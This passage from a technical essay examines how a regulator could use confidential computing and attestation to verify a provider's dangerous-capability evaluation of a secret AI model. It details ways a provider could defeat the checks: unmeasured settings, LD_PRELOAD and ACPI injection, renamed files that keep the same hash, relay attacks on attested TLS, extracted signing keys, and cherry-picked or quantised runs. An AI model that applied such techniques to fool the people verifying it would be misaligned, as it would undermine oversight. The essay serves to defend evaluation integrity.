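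Cloudflare also signed the state of the log for each period separately, without linking it to the previous period's. Hess and colleagues pointed out that Cloudflare and Meta together could therefore rewrite the log's history and show different versions to different people. Researchers could catch this only by comparing every period one by one. Meta replied that the attack requires two separate companies to cooperate and that future versions would allow cryptographic verification. The reply is reasonable for ordinary users, but a regulator examining Meta would want the periods linked, because Cloudflare is Meta's contractor.

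### Inputs that the measurement misses

The correct image can still give the wrong answer if the provider controls an input that the image reads after launch. Suppose E takes the number of questions from an environment variable, a named setting that programs look up when they start. The provider could set it to 50 instead of 500 and order the questions so that the first 50 produce a low score. Every measurement would still match, because the kernel and E would be the approved versions.

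Hess and colleagues found a more powerful version of this in Private Processing. At start-up, the virtual machine copied settings from an unmeasured disk that the host supplied. One file on the disk set environment variables for a program that ran with full privileges. An engineer with access to the host could have added LD_PRELOAD to that file, a Linux variable that makes a program load extra code before its own. The same disk could have supplied the malicious code as a file named evil.json, because the machine copied every .json file in a folder meant for transparency proofs. The machine would still have passed attestation while running the attacker's code.

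Meta now permits only a fixed set of variables and limits their values to 50 characters, which may be letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes. This prevents code injection, but it would not be enough for E because the rules would still allow "50" as the number of questions. A regulator would need the setting to be inside the image or otherwise measured.

The reviewers also wrote to the virtual machine's memory through the host's ACPI tables, as the BadAML attack does. They used QEMU to pass the machine a table defining a fake device, and confirmed that the table had written a value they chose to an address in supposedly protected memory. The launch measurement did not change, because AMD's hardware does not measure the tables at launch. Meta replaced the bootloader with one based on Project Oak's Stage0 firmware. The launch measurement now includes the table's expected hash, which the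 bootloader compares with the hash of the table it receives.

Stored firmware settings can cause the same problem. In QEMU documentation on an older version of AMD's technology, Murik warns that the measurement leaves out the area where firmware normally saves its variables. The operator has to build firmware that saves no variables, or the host could change the firmware's behaviour between boots.

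A check inside the image is also useless if the machine carries on after the check fails. Private Processing was supposed to verify the model weights and prompts before starting its main service. When the reviewers altered one of these files, the verification program printed an error and stopped, but the main service started anyway. Meta fixed this, and in a repeat test the service did not start after a failed check. Trail of Bits recommends testing with deliberately bad inputs, and a regulator could do the same by giving E's image an altered copy of D and confirming that the image does not run.

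Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) gives the general rule that a TEE should either measure data at boot or treat it as potentially hostile. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes a convenient way to measure many settings at once. The company lists the software containers, the model and the resources in one configuration file and puts that file's hash in the kernel command line. Because the launch measurements cover the command line, they indirectly cover the file. At start-up, a measured program hashes the file on disk and compares the result with the hash in the command line.

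Files can also change after the machine has checked them. The provider's hypervisor controls the disk, so it could supply the right file when E checks a signature and a different one when E reads the file again. Linux's dm-verity feature detects such changes on read-only disks. It builds a Merkle tree over the disk and checks each block against the root hash whenever a program reads that block. If the block has changed, the program gets an error instead of the data.

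Writable disks are harder to protect. Tinfoil offers encrypted volumes for keeping data between restarts, but acknowledges that the host could restore an older copy. If E saved partial results on such a volume, the provider might be able to roll it back to an earlier point. E should therefore keep its results in protected memory until it finishes.

### Matching the model weights

The developer could put M in the initial disk along with E, but the machine would then have to measure hundreds of gigabytes at launch, and every new model would need a new image. Dm-verity gives the same result with less trouble. Tinfoil (2026) describes how its open-source tool, Modelwrap, does this:

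1. It downloads a specific version of a model from Hugging Face, a public repository, checks the files and arranges them in a standard order.
2. It packs them into a read-only disk image, builds a Merkle tree over blocks of 4 kilobytes and outputs the root hash.
3. The root hash goes into the kernel command line, so that the launch measurements cover it before the machine has read any weights.
4. When the inference server (the program that runs the model) reads the weights, the kernel checks every block against the root hash.

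Each hash in this tree covers 128 items instead of two, so four levels are enough even for a 554-gigabyte model. The tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the disk image. Preparing that model took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, and preparing a 183-gigabyte open OpenAI model took just over four minutes. On a fast disk, loading a model takes about 80% longer with verification, but inference runs at full speed because the weights are already in the GPU's memory.

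Alternatively, E can record the hash of M in RTMR3, or in the data it supplies when it requests a report. This lets the regulator see which model E loaded without fixing the choice at launch. E must hash the in-memory copy that it sends to the GPU, because a second read from the disk might return different weights.

Anyone can check the root hash of a public model by running Modelwrap on the same files. M is secret, so its developer would calculate the hash and declare it to the regulator. A match between the measured and declared hashes shows that E ran on the declared weights. To check whether the developer later releases the same weights, the regulator would also need an attested hash from the released service.

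A mismatch can occur even if nobody has substituted another model. Developers often quantise a model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory, or shard it, splitting the weights into separate files for several GPUs. Both change the files and therefore the hash. Sharding keeps the weights' values the same, but quantisation changes them, so the model's answers may differ. The regulator should ask for the hash of the files that the provider will actually load. If it has only the hash of the original, it also needs evidence that the conversion was faithful, for instance from a measured program that did the conversion inside a TEE.

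The hash can also match when the model in use has changed. Some inference servers can quantise weights after reading them. Dm-verity would confirm that the disk contained the full-precision M, while the GPU ran a less precise version that might score lower on D. The regulator therefore needs the server's settings as well as the weights, including the precision and maximum input length. Prompts and grading rules matter for the same reason. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a signed record for AI-assisted grant decisions that includes measurements of the model and the scoring rubric.

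Even a sound hash function gives poor evidence if a program applies it to the wrong data. Meta's log entries for model weights and prompts each cover a folder of files. Hess and colleagues found that Meta hashed each file's contents, sorted the results alphabetically by filename, and hashed the list. The hash did not include the filenames, so someone could rename the files and get the same digest as long as their contents stayed in the same order.

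Suppose a provider used this method for a folder containing M and an older, weaker model that E does not use:

| Position | Contents | Declared name | Name during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Older model | archive | model |
| 2 | M | model | unused |

E loads whichever file is named "model". The digest is H(H(older model) ‖ H(M)) in both cases, but E tests the older model during the run. The reviewers' fix is to pack the folder into a single archive that preserves the file names, and hash it.

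Meta had not fixed this problem by the end of the review, according to the detailed finding and the fix review, although one passage in the executive summary calls it resolved. Meta answered that these files do not contain or permit unmeasured code, and that its code review and access controls make the attack harder while it considers longer-term measures. That is a fair reason to rate the problem as low for a service whose main promise is privacy. The same problem would be serious in an evaluation, because a provider can cheat by swapping one harmless file for another without running any malicious code.

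### Images whose source is secret

Providers may refuse to publish source code, particularly for the software that makes their inference fast, but they can still publish the binaries, which are the files the machine runs.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers handle AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. In a text reposted on the forum of ComputerBase, a German technology site, Apple commits to publishing every production image for these servers, including the operating system and applications, so that researchers can compare it with the measurements in an append-only log. Apple commits to publishing each image within 90 days of its log entry, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out before then.

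Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes how researchers can check the log's consistency, download the binaries for a release and run them in a virtual machine on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. They can also send requests to demonstration models and modify the software to see how it behaves. The applications are identical to those on the servers, but Apple has adapted the kernel and boot process for the virtual machine, so tests there are weaker evidence about those parts.

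Researchers can use these tools to look for features that should not exist. For example, Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* promises that the servers have no privileged interface that would let its staff bypass the privacy protections, even during a serious outage. Finding such an interface in a published binary would prove that Apple had broken this promise, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that Apple has kept it.

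Hess and colleagues give an example of how small a backdoor can be. The virtual firmware in Private Processing compared the kernel's hash with an approved value. The Meta engineer who was compiling this firmware by hand could have changed it to compare only the first 4 bytes of each hash instead of all 32. The altered firmware would have behaved normally in every ordinary test, and its new measurement would have gone into the log as part of a routine update. But 4 bytes allow only about 4.3 billion values, so a computer could soon find a malicious initial disk whose hash began with the right 4 bytes. The reviewers thought even Meta's security engineers would be very unlikely to discover such a change.

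Meta has since automated its builds, with provenance checks, and records the version and hash of each open-source component. This makes it harder for one employee to tamper with a build alone. It protects much less against a decision by Meta itself to do so, because Meta runs the build. The images were not fully reproducible when the review ended, and in April 2026 Trail of Bits still described full reproducibility as a challenge.

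Reviewers bound by confidentiality can inspect what a company won't publish. Meta planned to release its virtual machine images publicly but to show its model weights and prompts only to outside security firms under non-disclosure agreements. NCC Group (2025), which spent 115 person-days reviewing the message summaries, notes that Cloudflare's log includes hashes of the prompts. A reviewer can therefore check that the file it inspected matches the hash in the log. The public has to trust the reviewer, which the company chooses and pays, and each review covers the software as it stood on a certain date.

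A regulator could improve on this by choosing the reviewer itself. The reviewer would read the source on the provider's premises, watch or repeat the build, and give the regulator only the resulting reference value. If Apple's timetable applied to E, the regulator might have to wait up to 90 days to see the image. It could refuse to accept a result until the inspection was finished. For urgent security fixes, Hess and colleagues suggest that an independent reviewer examine the change and publicly attest to the result before the company can release the image.

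Tinfoil needs less of this because all its security-critical components are open source. It fixes the versions of the firmware, the virtual machine image and the model in its public configuration file. GitHub's build service then computes the expected measurements, signs them and enters them in a public log run by Sigstore, an open-source signing project. The customer's software compares the logged measurements with the chip's report before sending any data. Tinfoil says that the log shows which binary GitHub built, but that an auditor has to rebuild the image to confirm that it matches the source.

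By default, Tinfoil's client software accepts any release from the approved repository that has valid provenance and a recent enough freshness record. This suits customers who want updates without interruption, but it would be too loose for E, since the provider could choose whichever recent release gave the most convenient score. A newer feature, which Tinfoil's documentation lists as beta, lets a customer accept only the release with a specified hash, and a regulator should use it.

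## Tying a report to a time, a connection and a place

A regulator who has rebuilt the image and matched every hash knows which software some certified chip recorded, but not yet when the chip signed the report, whether it belongs to the machine at the other end of the network connection, or whose building it is in. A provider could use a genuine report to mislead the regulator about any of these.

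### When the chip signed

Intel's and AMD's reports contain no date, so the regulator in the example uses a nonce, 32 random bytes that it chose on the morning of the run. Any report containing those bytes must have been made after the regulator chose them. Without a nonce, somebody could present an old report that no longer describes the machine, which IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) calls a replay attack. In a talk at FOSDEM, Usama and Peg (2026) described replay attacks on protocols in which the machine makes its report before the connection opens.

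The nonce is evidence of timing only for the party that chose it. Suppose the developer released M in March, and a court asks a year later whether E ran before the release. The regulator produces the report and testifies that it chose the nonce in February. But nothing in a random number shows when it was chosen, so the regulator and the provider could have run E in April, after complaints about M, and told the same story. The verifier's signed result includes a time, but the court has to take the regulator's word for that too. If E writes the time into its results, that time usually comes from a clock that the provider's host or network has set.

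To convince the court, the regulator needs outside evidence of the earliest and latest times at which the chip could have signed. A transparency log can supply both. For a run on 1 February, the steps would be:

1. At 09:00, the regulator downloads the log's latest signed root hash r, picks its own random number k, and sends the provider the nonce H(r ‖ k).
2. At 15:00, E finishes and the chip signs a report containing this nonce.
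3. At 16:00, the regulator enters the hash of the report in the log.

The court can recompute the nonce from r and k. Nobody could have predicted r before the log published it, because r depends on every entry that strangers had added by then. The chip must therefore have signed after the log published r. The new log entry shows that the report existed by 16:00, without revealing its contents. Because k is secret, the provider can't work out the nonce and start runs before the regulator asks for one.

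A timestamping service could replace the third step by signing the report's hash together with the current time. This is simpler, but the court has to trust one company's clock and key. With a log, a backdated entry would contradict the copies that other people already hold.

### Old reports and revoked keys

Suppose Intel revokes the machine's key in 2028 because someone has stolen it. Every report the key ever signed, including the genuine ones, now fails a fresh check. But if the log has held the hash of E's report since February 2027, a thief who got the key in 2028 cannot have forged that report. The log entry can therefore give a verifier grounds to trust an old report after the key is revoked.

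However, the date of the theft is often unknown, and a revocation list shows only when Intel revoked the key. If the provider took the key from its own machine, it may have done so before E ran. In that case, the log entry would show only that the forgery is old.

A firmware flaw discovered later is harder to deal with, because it was already there when E ran. Gloria Z recommends treating deployments on earlier versions as insecure as soon as a patch exists. That is sensible for a running service but too strict for an archive, since nearly all firmware eventually needs a security patch and nearly every report would lose its value. The regulator should instead ask whether the flaw could have changed S and whether the provider could have known about it. If both are true and the result still matters, the regulator should run E again on a patched machine. It can do this only if it has kept the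 image and D and can still get M with the same hash.

The regulator should also archive the certificates, the boot log, and the revocation lists and version data that were current on the day the report was checked. A later reader needs these to reproduce the original verdict, and needs up-to-date data to decide whether to still trust it.

### Tying the report to a connection

E's score does not depend on a secure connection, because the report contains a hash of the results file. Secrets sent to the machine do need one, and before the regulator sends D, it must know that the machine that will decrypt the questions is the one in the report. Customers who send prompts to an attested model have the same problem, since a provider could show them a report from a machine running M and route their prompts to a cheaper model. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual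 Machines* (2026) warns that a valid server identity and a valid report are not enough if they belong to different endpoints.

Secure connections usually rely on Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web pages. A TLS connection begins with a handshake in which the two ends agree on encryption keys and the server normally presents a certificate for its name. Attested TLS combines this with a report. In a basic version, software in the confidential virtual machine generates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key in the report's 64-byte field. The client checks the report and then makes the server prove, during the handshake, that it holds the private key. If that key never leaves protected memory, only the attested machine can provide this proof.

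In the running example, the 32-byte nonce and 32 bytes for the results already fill the field. E can make room by hashing several items together and sending the items alongside the report so the verifier can recompute the hash.

### What the formal analyses found

Two linked analyses have shown that many attested TLS designs do not guarantee that the client is talking to the attested machine. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines Intel's RA-TLS protocol and an IETF proposal that adds freshness to it. Both protocols send the report in place of the ordinary certificate. The client therefore learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is, and an attacker can divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. This does little damage while every TEE is uncompromised, but Sardar and colleagues point out that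 a single compromised TEE anywhere could break the security of all such connections.

The other analysis, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), covers designs in which the machine produces its report during the handshake. It describes seven ways of tying the report to the connection, using the client's random numbers, the server's public key, a value derived early in the handshake, or combinations of them. The researchers modelled all seven in ProVerif, a tool that searches protocols for attacks, and found that each allowed a relay attack, in which the client accepts a genuine report from one machine while connected to another.

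These designs fail because the machine signs its report before the key that will encrypt the application's data exists, so the report cannot authenticate that key. But the attacker must first extract the temporary private key that the attested machine uses in the handshake, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US vulnerability database.

OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists the vulnerability's severity as high, at 7.5 out of 10. The score is based on a complex attack by someone with local access and some privileges on the system. A provider attacking its own machine already has both, so the flaw is more serious for the regulator than the score indicates.

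The NVD entry covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system, on Intel and AMD hardware. In September 2026, Sardar and colleagues still considered Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI system vulnerable. By then, Privasys, another affected vendor, had moved two of its libraries to a different design, and the Confidential Computing Consortium had archived its own vulnerable implementation. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar's abstract for a talk, notes that Trail of Bits did not discover the attack when it reviewed Meta's system.

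Sardar and colleagues also list security advisories with scores up to 10, but some of these concern faults unrelated to the connection. The highest score, for example, is for Contrast policies that failed to detect substituted images. The researchers compare their score of 7.5 with scores of 2.5 to 5.9 for several hardware flaws, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. That ranking is unreliable for the regulator's purposes because the attacks that need physical access have no score.

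### Attesting after the handshake

The researchers recommend that developers urgently switch to attestation after the handshake, when the connection's keys exist. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, specify one way to do this. The machine computes

```
exported = TLS-Exporter("Attestation", context, 32)
binder   = Hash(public_key ‖ exported)
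```

and includes the binder in its report. The exporter is a standard TLS function that derives a value from the connection's own secrets, here 32 bytes long. The context comes from the client's request and can contain the verifier's nonce. The client computes the same binder and compares the two.

If an impostor sits between the regulator and the attested machine, there are two connections with different secrets. The machine calculates its binder from its connection to the impostor, while the regulator calculates one from its own connection, so the values differ and the regulator sends nothing.

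The protection depends on the software in the virtual machine. The TLS code must run inside the TEE and not leak the connection's keys, and the measurement must cover that code. The handshake's signing key must be created in the TEE and stay there. The specification bans resumed connections, which would skip the fresh key exchange. A long-running service must repeat the attestation periodically, because each report is valid only for the moment the machine produces it.

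Van Lare (2026) wrote *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* in reply to news coverage that called confidential computing broken. He heads engineering at Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software. He argues that the fault lies in how these protocols tie a report to a connection, and that the hardware's root of trust and remote attestation itself are unaffected. This is right, and the researchers' analysis assumes sound hardware. Van Lare suggests attesting a machine first, releasing a shared secret only if it passes, and building the connection from that secret.

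His claim that diversion to another location then becomes impossible is too strong. A machine in the wrong data centre that runs the approved software would pass attestation and receive the secret. An impostor with a stolen attestation key would too. His method, like attestation after the handshake, needs a separate check on whose machine it is.

The remedies are not yet standards. In September 2026, IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* listed only one document as adopted by the working group, covering use cases and security goals. The handshake and post-handshake designs were still individual proposals. Sardar and colleagues describe the formal analysis of their remedy as work in progress. The seven failures don't prove that every handshake design fails. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* proposes attesting the server's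 contribution to the key exchange while keeping its ordinary certificate. But until someone has analysed such a design as thoroughly, a regulator should send D only after a post-handshake check and should also verify the server's certificate.

### Who holds the chip

A report doesn't give the chip's location, even when the connection is perfectly bound. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that someone could run Google's published firmware on a machine in their basement and get a report just like one from Google's data centre. The identifier Google now writes into the MROWNER field does not solve this, because that person's own hypervisor could write the same value.

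Location matters because researchers with physical access to servers have obtained signing keys and produced reports that passed verification. Intel and AMD both said their products are not meant to protect against attacks that require physical access, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. The Ritual essay adds that microcode cannot fix the problem on Intel's chips and that AMD plans no firmware update.

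The chip makers' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, because large data centres have guards, cameras and biometric locks that keep most attackers away from the servers. But these measures don't protect against the provider itself, which employs the guards.

With an extracted key, a provider could sign a report containing the approved measurements, the regulator's nonce and the hash of a fabricated results file. The report would pass every CPU check in the sample policy. The provider could leave its customers' machines untouched, because one compromised server could sign reports for any run the provider wanted to fake. The Ritual essay argues that a physical attack inside a large data centre involves many people and is hard to hide. The risk of discovery is a weaker deterrent if a few trusted employees can work on a single server elsewhere.

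The regulator can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from chips whose custody it has some reason to trust. To do this, it needs a list of those chips' identifiers and a reason to believe the list is accurate.

### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement

Intel has designed a standard way to state who owns a machine. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, specify the format, which works as follows:

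1. Each Intel platform has an identifier, the Platform Instance Identity (PIID), which comes with its attestation evidence.
2. An issuer signs a statement that the machine with this PIID belongs to a named owner between two dates. The owner's name should preferably be an internet domain, such as csp.example.
3. The verifier checks the issuer's signature against a root certificate that it obtained separately, and checks the dates.
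4. The verifier compares the PIID in the statement with the one in the evidence. They must match exactly.
5. If they match, the verifier adds the owner's name to its result, and should add the issuer's. The relying party's policy decides whether to accept them.

The endorsement would let a customer of Google distinguish Google's machines from the one in the engineer's basement. It helps the regulator much less if the provider issues it, because a provider that extracted the key from one of its own endorsed machines could forge reports that carry a valid endorsement. Bronk and colleagues state that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer. The endorsement also names an owner but gives no address, so it does not by itself show which building the machine is in.

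However, the issuer and the owner can be different organisations. The regulator could therefore appoint an inspector to issue the endorsements and reject any that the provider signed itself.

The format has no way to revoke a single endorsement, so its expiry date matters. Intel's software sets a default lifetime of five years, which would be far too long for the regulator. Bronk and colleagues recommend short lifetimes and suggest renewing endorsements when Intel issues security updates. An owner can also reset a machine to its factory state, which gives it a new PIID and makes every earlier endorsement useless. This helps after a suspected theft, because reports forged under the old identity no longer match a current endorsement.

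The specification was still a draft in July 2026, and that version expires on 24 January 2027. The Ritual essay, from the first half of 2026, reported that the tools had not shipped and that hosting companies such as OVH did not yet sign anything about custody. The July draft does refer to an Intel generator and verifier, so at least some software exists. The essay reported no known equivalent for AMD.

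Some providers already sign custody statements themselves. Azure does so through the certificate for its virtual TPM, and Amazon's signature on a Nitro report serves the same purpose.

### Witnesses, inspections and seals

Proof of Cloud, an alliance of organisations that use TEEs, relies on witnesses instead of the operator's signature. At its first level, people verify that specific hardware is under a particular provider's control. A second level would link the hardware's identity to a TPM in the same machine, using Data Center Execution Assurance. Flashbots helped design this protocol, which combines the chip maker's root of trust with the data-centre operator's. A third level would monitor machines continuously.

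Only the first level was operating when the Ritual engineer wrote, and the planned public register could not yet be searched. Checking every processor by hand is impractical for a large fleet. A witness can confirm who had the machine on the day of the visit, but not what the owner did to it before or afterwards.

A regulator with a right of entry could do better. An inspection that uses Intel's endorsement might go like this:

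1. The inspector opens the server and looks for devices that do not belong there.
2. The operator resets the machine to its factory state while the inspector watches, and registers its new identity with Intel.
3. The inspector disconnects the machine from the provider's network, sends it a nonce and receives a report. With the network connected, the machine could have passed the nonce to another one elsewhere.
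4. The inspector signs an endorsement for the new PIID that lasts until the next visit.
5. The inspector seals the case and leaves a camera that the regulator controls.

The tamper-evident seal would record a break-in but not prevent one. The regulator would learn of an opened case at the next visit, or sooner if the camera showed it. A report from the machine would therefore be provisional until an inspector had found the seal intact. If the decision to release M can't wait, an inspector can return on the day E finishes.

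This would be practical for E, which needs only one suitable machine. The regulator could even own that machine, so the provider would have no access to it, but the developer would then have to trust the regulator with M. Inspecting every server that runs a popular AI service would take far more work.

### Using several chip makers

The regulator could also have E run on both an Intel machine and an AMD machine and compare the scores. A dishonest chip maker could then fake only one of the two results. But a provider with physical access to both machines might extract both keys, so the comparison guards mainly against dishonest chip makers. If both machines use NVIDIA GPUs, the GPU evidence also still depends on one company's root key.

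The Ritual essay points out that running one workload with several operators makes the result harder to falsify but the workload's secrets easier to steal. Suppose there are three operators, each with an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. A false score goes unnoticed only if all three are corrupt, and the probability of that is 0.1³, or 0.1%. But M leaks if any one of them is corrupt, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The developer could reasonably refuse to send its weights to three places to make S more reliable.

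### Open hardware

A chip with a published design would let outsiders look for mistakes and backdoors. Gloria Z lists OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square as established open projects, and notes that some open designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks. These are small security components that could not run M. Factories and supply chains are also opaque, so outsiders cannot easily confirm that a finished chip matches its published design.

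Some researchers want to remove the stored key as well. A physically unclonable function derives a key from tiny, accidental differences between chips whenever the key is needed, and probing the chip tends to destroy those differences. The Trustless TEE Initiative is pursuing this approach together with open chip designs and methods for inspecting finished silicon. According to the Ritual essay, developing the signing component is a four-year programme, and the full TEE needs a feasibility study before work on building it starts.

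### Domestic regulators and rival states

All the remedies short of new hardware leave the chip maker as a root of trust. Gloria Z points out that anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new key, can produce valid reports for any measurement without having the chip. The Ritual engineer thinks Intel and AMD almost certainly keep root key material for the processors they ship, and that the US government could use a national security letter to secretly compel them to hand it over. He calls this speculative. He describes these letters as demands for records, so they may not cover signing keys, but a government might have other ways to get them.

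A US regulator checking a US cloud company can probably accept this risk. Intel gains little from a false score for somebody else's model and would lose a lot if caught certifying fake keys. The regulator can also question Intel's staff under domestic law. The argument fails if the chip maker is also the provider, as with Amazon's Nitro.

A European regulator is in a less comfortable position, because the main chip makers are abroad. Sardar (2026) cites this dependence as an example of a lack of accountability in confidential computing. According to Sardar and colleagues, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, told The Register that confidential computing alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty. But a European regulator worried about a provider's score, and not about US espionage, may still find Intel's signature good enough.

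Rival states would each have reason to doubt the other's reports. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit certain training runs, and both use American chips. China could not rely on reports from US data centres, because Washington might compel the chip maker to certify a false key. The United States could trust the chip maker but not whoever holds the machines in China, where the state would have plenty of time to extract keys. Gloria Z therefore says a treaty would have to deal with both physical attacks and collusion by the chip maker, and thinks relying only on chip makers from one country would likely be unacceptable.

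| Remedy | Domestic regulator checking a provider | Rival states checking each other |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership endorsement | Useful if the regulator's inspector signs it | Useful only if the other side's inspectors, or neutral ones, sign it |
| Proof of Cloud | A supplement to official inspection | Witnesses would need both sides' confidence |
| Inspection and seals | Practical for a few evaluation machines | Needs treaty rights of access and many more visits |
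| Several chip makers | Rarely worth the added risk to M | Worthwhile with a maker from each side, but doesn't stop key extraction |
| Open hardware | Welcome, but no reason to wait | Probably necessary for lasting trust, and years away |

Using chips from both sides is at least conceivable. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* tested its design on a TEE from Hygon, a Chinese chip maker. Gloria Z also suggests spreading trust across more keys. For example, each state could install its own signing component in a server, and a report would count only if both components had signed it. This would prevent a government from forging a report by controlling a single chip maker, but only if both components measured the software independently and could resist an owner with years of physical access.

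## From a known program to a claim about the workload's contents

Even if the regulator is satisfied that an inspected chip loaded the exact version of E that its experts read, it still doesn't know which model E tested or which questions E used. E can also run on an older model or a shortened dataset, and its measurement is the same each time.

The standard solution is to have E identify its own inputs. E hashes the model and the data as it reads them into protected memory, runs the test, and puts the hashes and the score into the part of the report that software can fill. The hardware's signature shows only that E supplied these values, but the regulator can believe them because it has read E's source code and knows that E computes them from the files it uses.

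### Binding the inputs and the score

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* gives a general form of this binding. A public program f takes a public input x and a secret input s, and produces r = f(x, s). The TEE signs the program's measurement m together with d = Hash(x, r). Leaving s out of d suits a company that wants to hide s, but the regulator has to identify M, which is secret, so E must also supply a hash of M.

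In the running example, d holds the nonce n and a hash of the results file, so E can write everything else the regulator needs into that file:

```
results = H(M) ‖ H(D) ‖ H(c) ‖ S
d       = n ‖ H(results)
report  = m, d, Sign(chip's key, m ‖ d)
```

Here c is the run's settings, such as numerical precision, random seed, maximum answer length and any standing instructions given to M. The developer declares H(M) in advance, and the regulator calculates H(D) and H(c) itself. When the report arrives, the regulator hashes the results file, compares that hash with the second half of d, and compares the three hashes in the file with the ones it expected.

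This catches most of the ways in which the provider's original claim could have been false:

| What the provider does | What the regulator finds |
|---|---|
| Runs an older, weaker model | H(M) differs from the declared hash |
| Removes questions from D | H(D) differs from the regulator's own hash |
| Changes how E grades answers | The measurement m differs from the reference value |
| Types in a lower S afterwards | The results file no longer matches d |
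| Runs E ten times and submits the lowest score | Nothing wrong |

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) suggests that verifiers discourage such cherry-picking by publishing nonces that expire. This limits repeated runs but doesn't prevent them, since a provider could run E on ten machines at once with the same nonce. The regulator can limit them further by releasing the key to D to a single attested virtual machine, with E written to run once and shut down. The provider then has to request the key again before a second run, and the regulator can ask why. Fixing the random seed also helps, because repeated runs should then give nearly the same score.

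If S is supposed to stay private, E should also add a long random string to the results file. With 500 questions there are only 501 possible scores, so anyone who knew the other hashes could try each score until the result matched d.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system for almost exactly this situation. The developer will not share its weights, the auditor will share its test only with the regulator, and neither trusts the operator of the machine. In each of the system's three protocols, the TEE first creates a key pair and obtains a report containing the public key, so the parties can encrypt their files in a way that only that TEE can decrypt.

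1. **Prepare** (optional). The developer sends the encrypted model. The TEE quantises it, signs the hashes of the full and quantised versions together, and returns the quantised version in encrypted form. The signed hashes go into a transparency log.
2. **Audit.** The developer sends the quantised model, and the auditor sends the test code and data. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the model or the test code from interfering with the measurements. It publishes one overall result and the attestation, then shuts down.
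3. **Inference.** A new TEE fetches the earlier attestations from the log. The developer loads the model, and the TEE stops if the hash is wrong. A user sends an encrypted prompt and gets back an answer with an attestation that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The audit result and the test's hash | The test code and questions |
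| Auditor | The audit result and the model's hash | The weights |
| Machine's operator | That an audit took place | The weights, the test and users' prompts |
| User | That the answer came from a model with a certain audit result | The weights and the test |

A user who receives a harmful answer can take the attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

Schnabl and colleagues describe the audit protocol's final attestation as binding the result to the model and the test, but their pseudocode passes only the hashes of the model and the test to the signing function and publishes the result separately. The operator carries every message out of the machine, so it could substitute a different result unless something else protected the original. Adding a hash of the result to the signed data, as in the formula for E, would fix this.

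The prepare step is riskier for E than for most tests. It lets the developer audit a quantised model and release the full one, assuming the two behave alike. In the prototype, a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the 16-bit version scored 58.9%. Part of the gap may come from differences in how much text each set-up could process at once. A developer would have no reason to exploit such a loss on a quality test, but S measures dangerous ability, so quantising M could bring the audited model under the limit while the released model stays above it. The regulator should insist on testing the version that people will use.

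### What the protection costs

The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: a news summarisation test, a set of user messages that includes attempts to provoke toxic answers, and MMLU. They compared the enclave with ordinary processors and a rented GPU.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
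|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Plain CPU, 4 cores, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Plain CPU, 8 cores, 4-bit model | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 |

In the paper, the method's stated cost is 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure matches the plain CPU ($2.61 / $0.12). The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU ($5.80 / $0.12). At its measured speed, the enclave would need 15 hours to produce 100,000 tokens, which the GPU would produce in about eight minutes.

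Very little of this cost comes from the protection itself. The enclave was 10% slower than a plain CPU with the same number of cores. It cost twice as much mainly because an enclave needs a larger rented machine, and the host keeps part of that machine. Most of the remaining cost comes from running a language model without a GPU.

Confidential GPUs remove that problem. In NVIDIA's measurements from July 2026, the largest loss of throughput was the 7.5% already mentioned, with short inputs and 128 simultaneous requests. With inputs of about 8,000 tokens, the loss never exceeded 3.6%. If a 7.5% loss applied to the GPU in the table, and a confidential GPU cost no more to rent, 100,000 tokens would cost about $0.13. Schnabl and colleagues had expected a GPU version of their system to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference, which now looks pessimistic. But NVIDIA attested the machine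 only once, at start-up, so its figures leave out the overhead of hashing a model and signing a report about each result.

### Attesting a task on a CPU and GPU together

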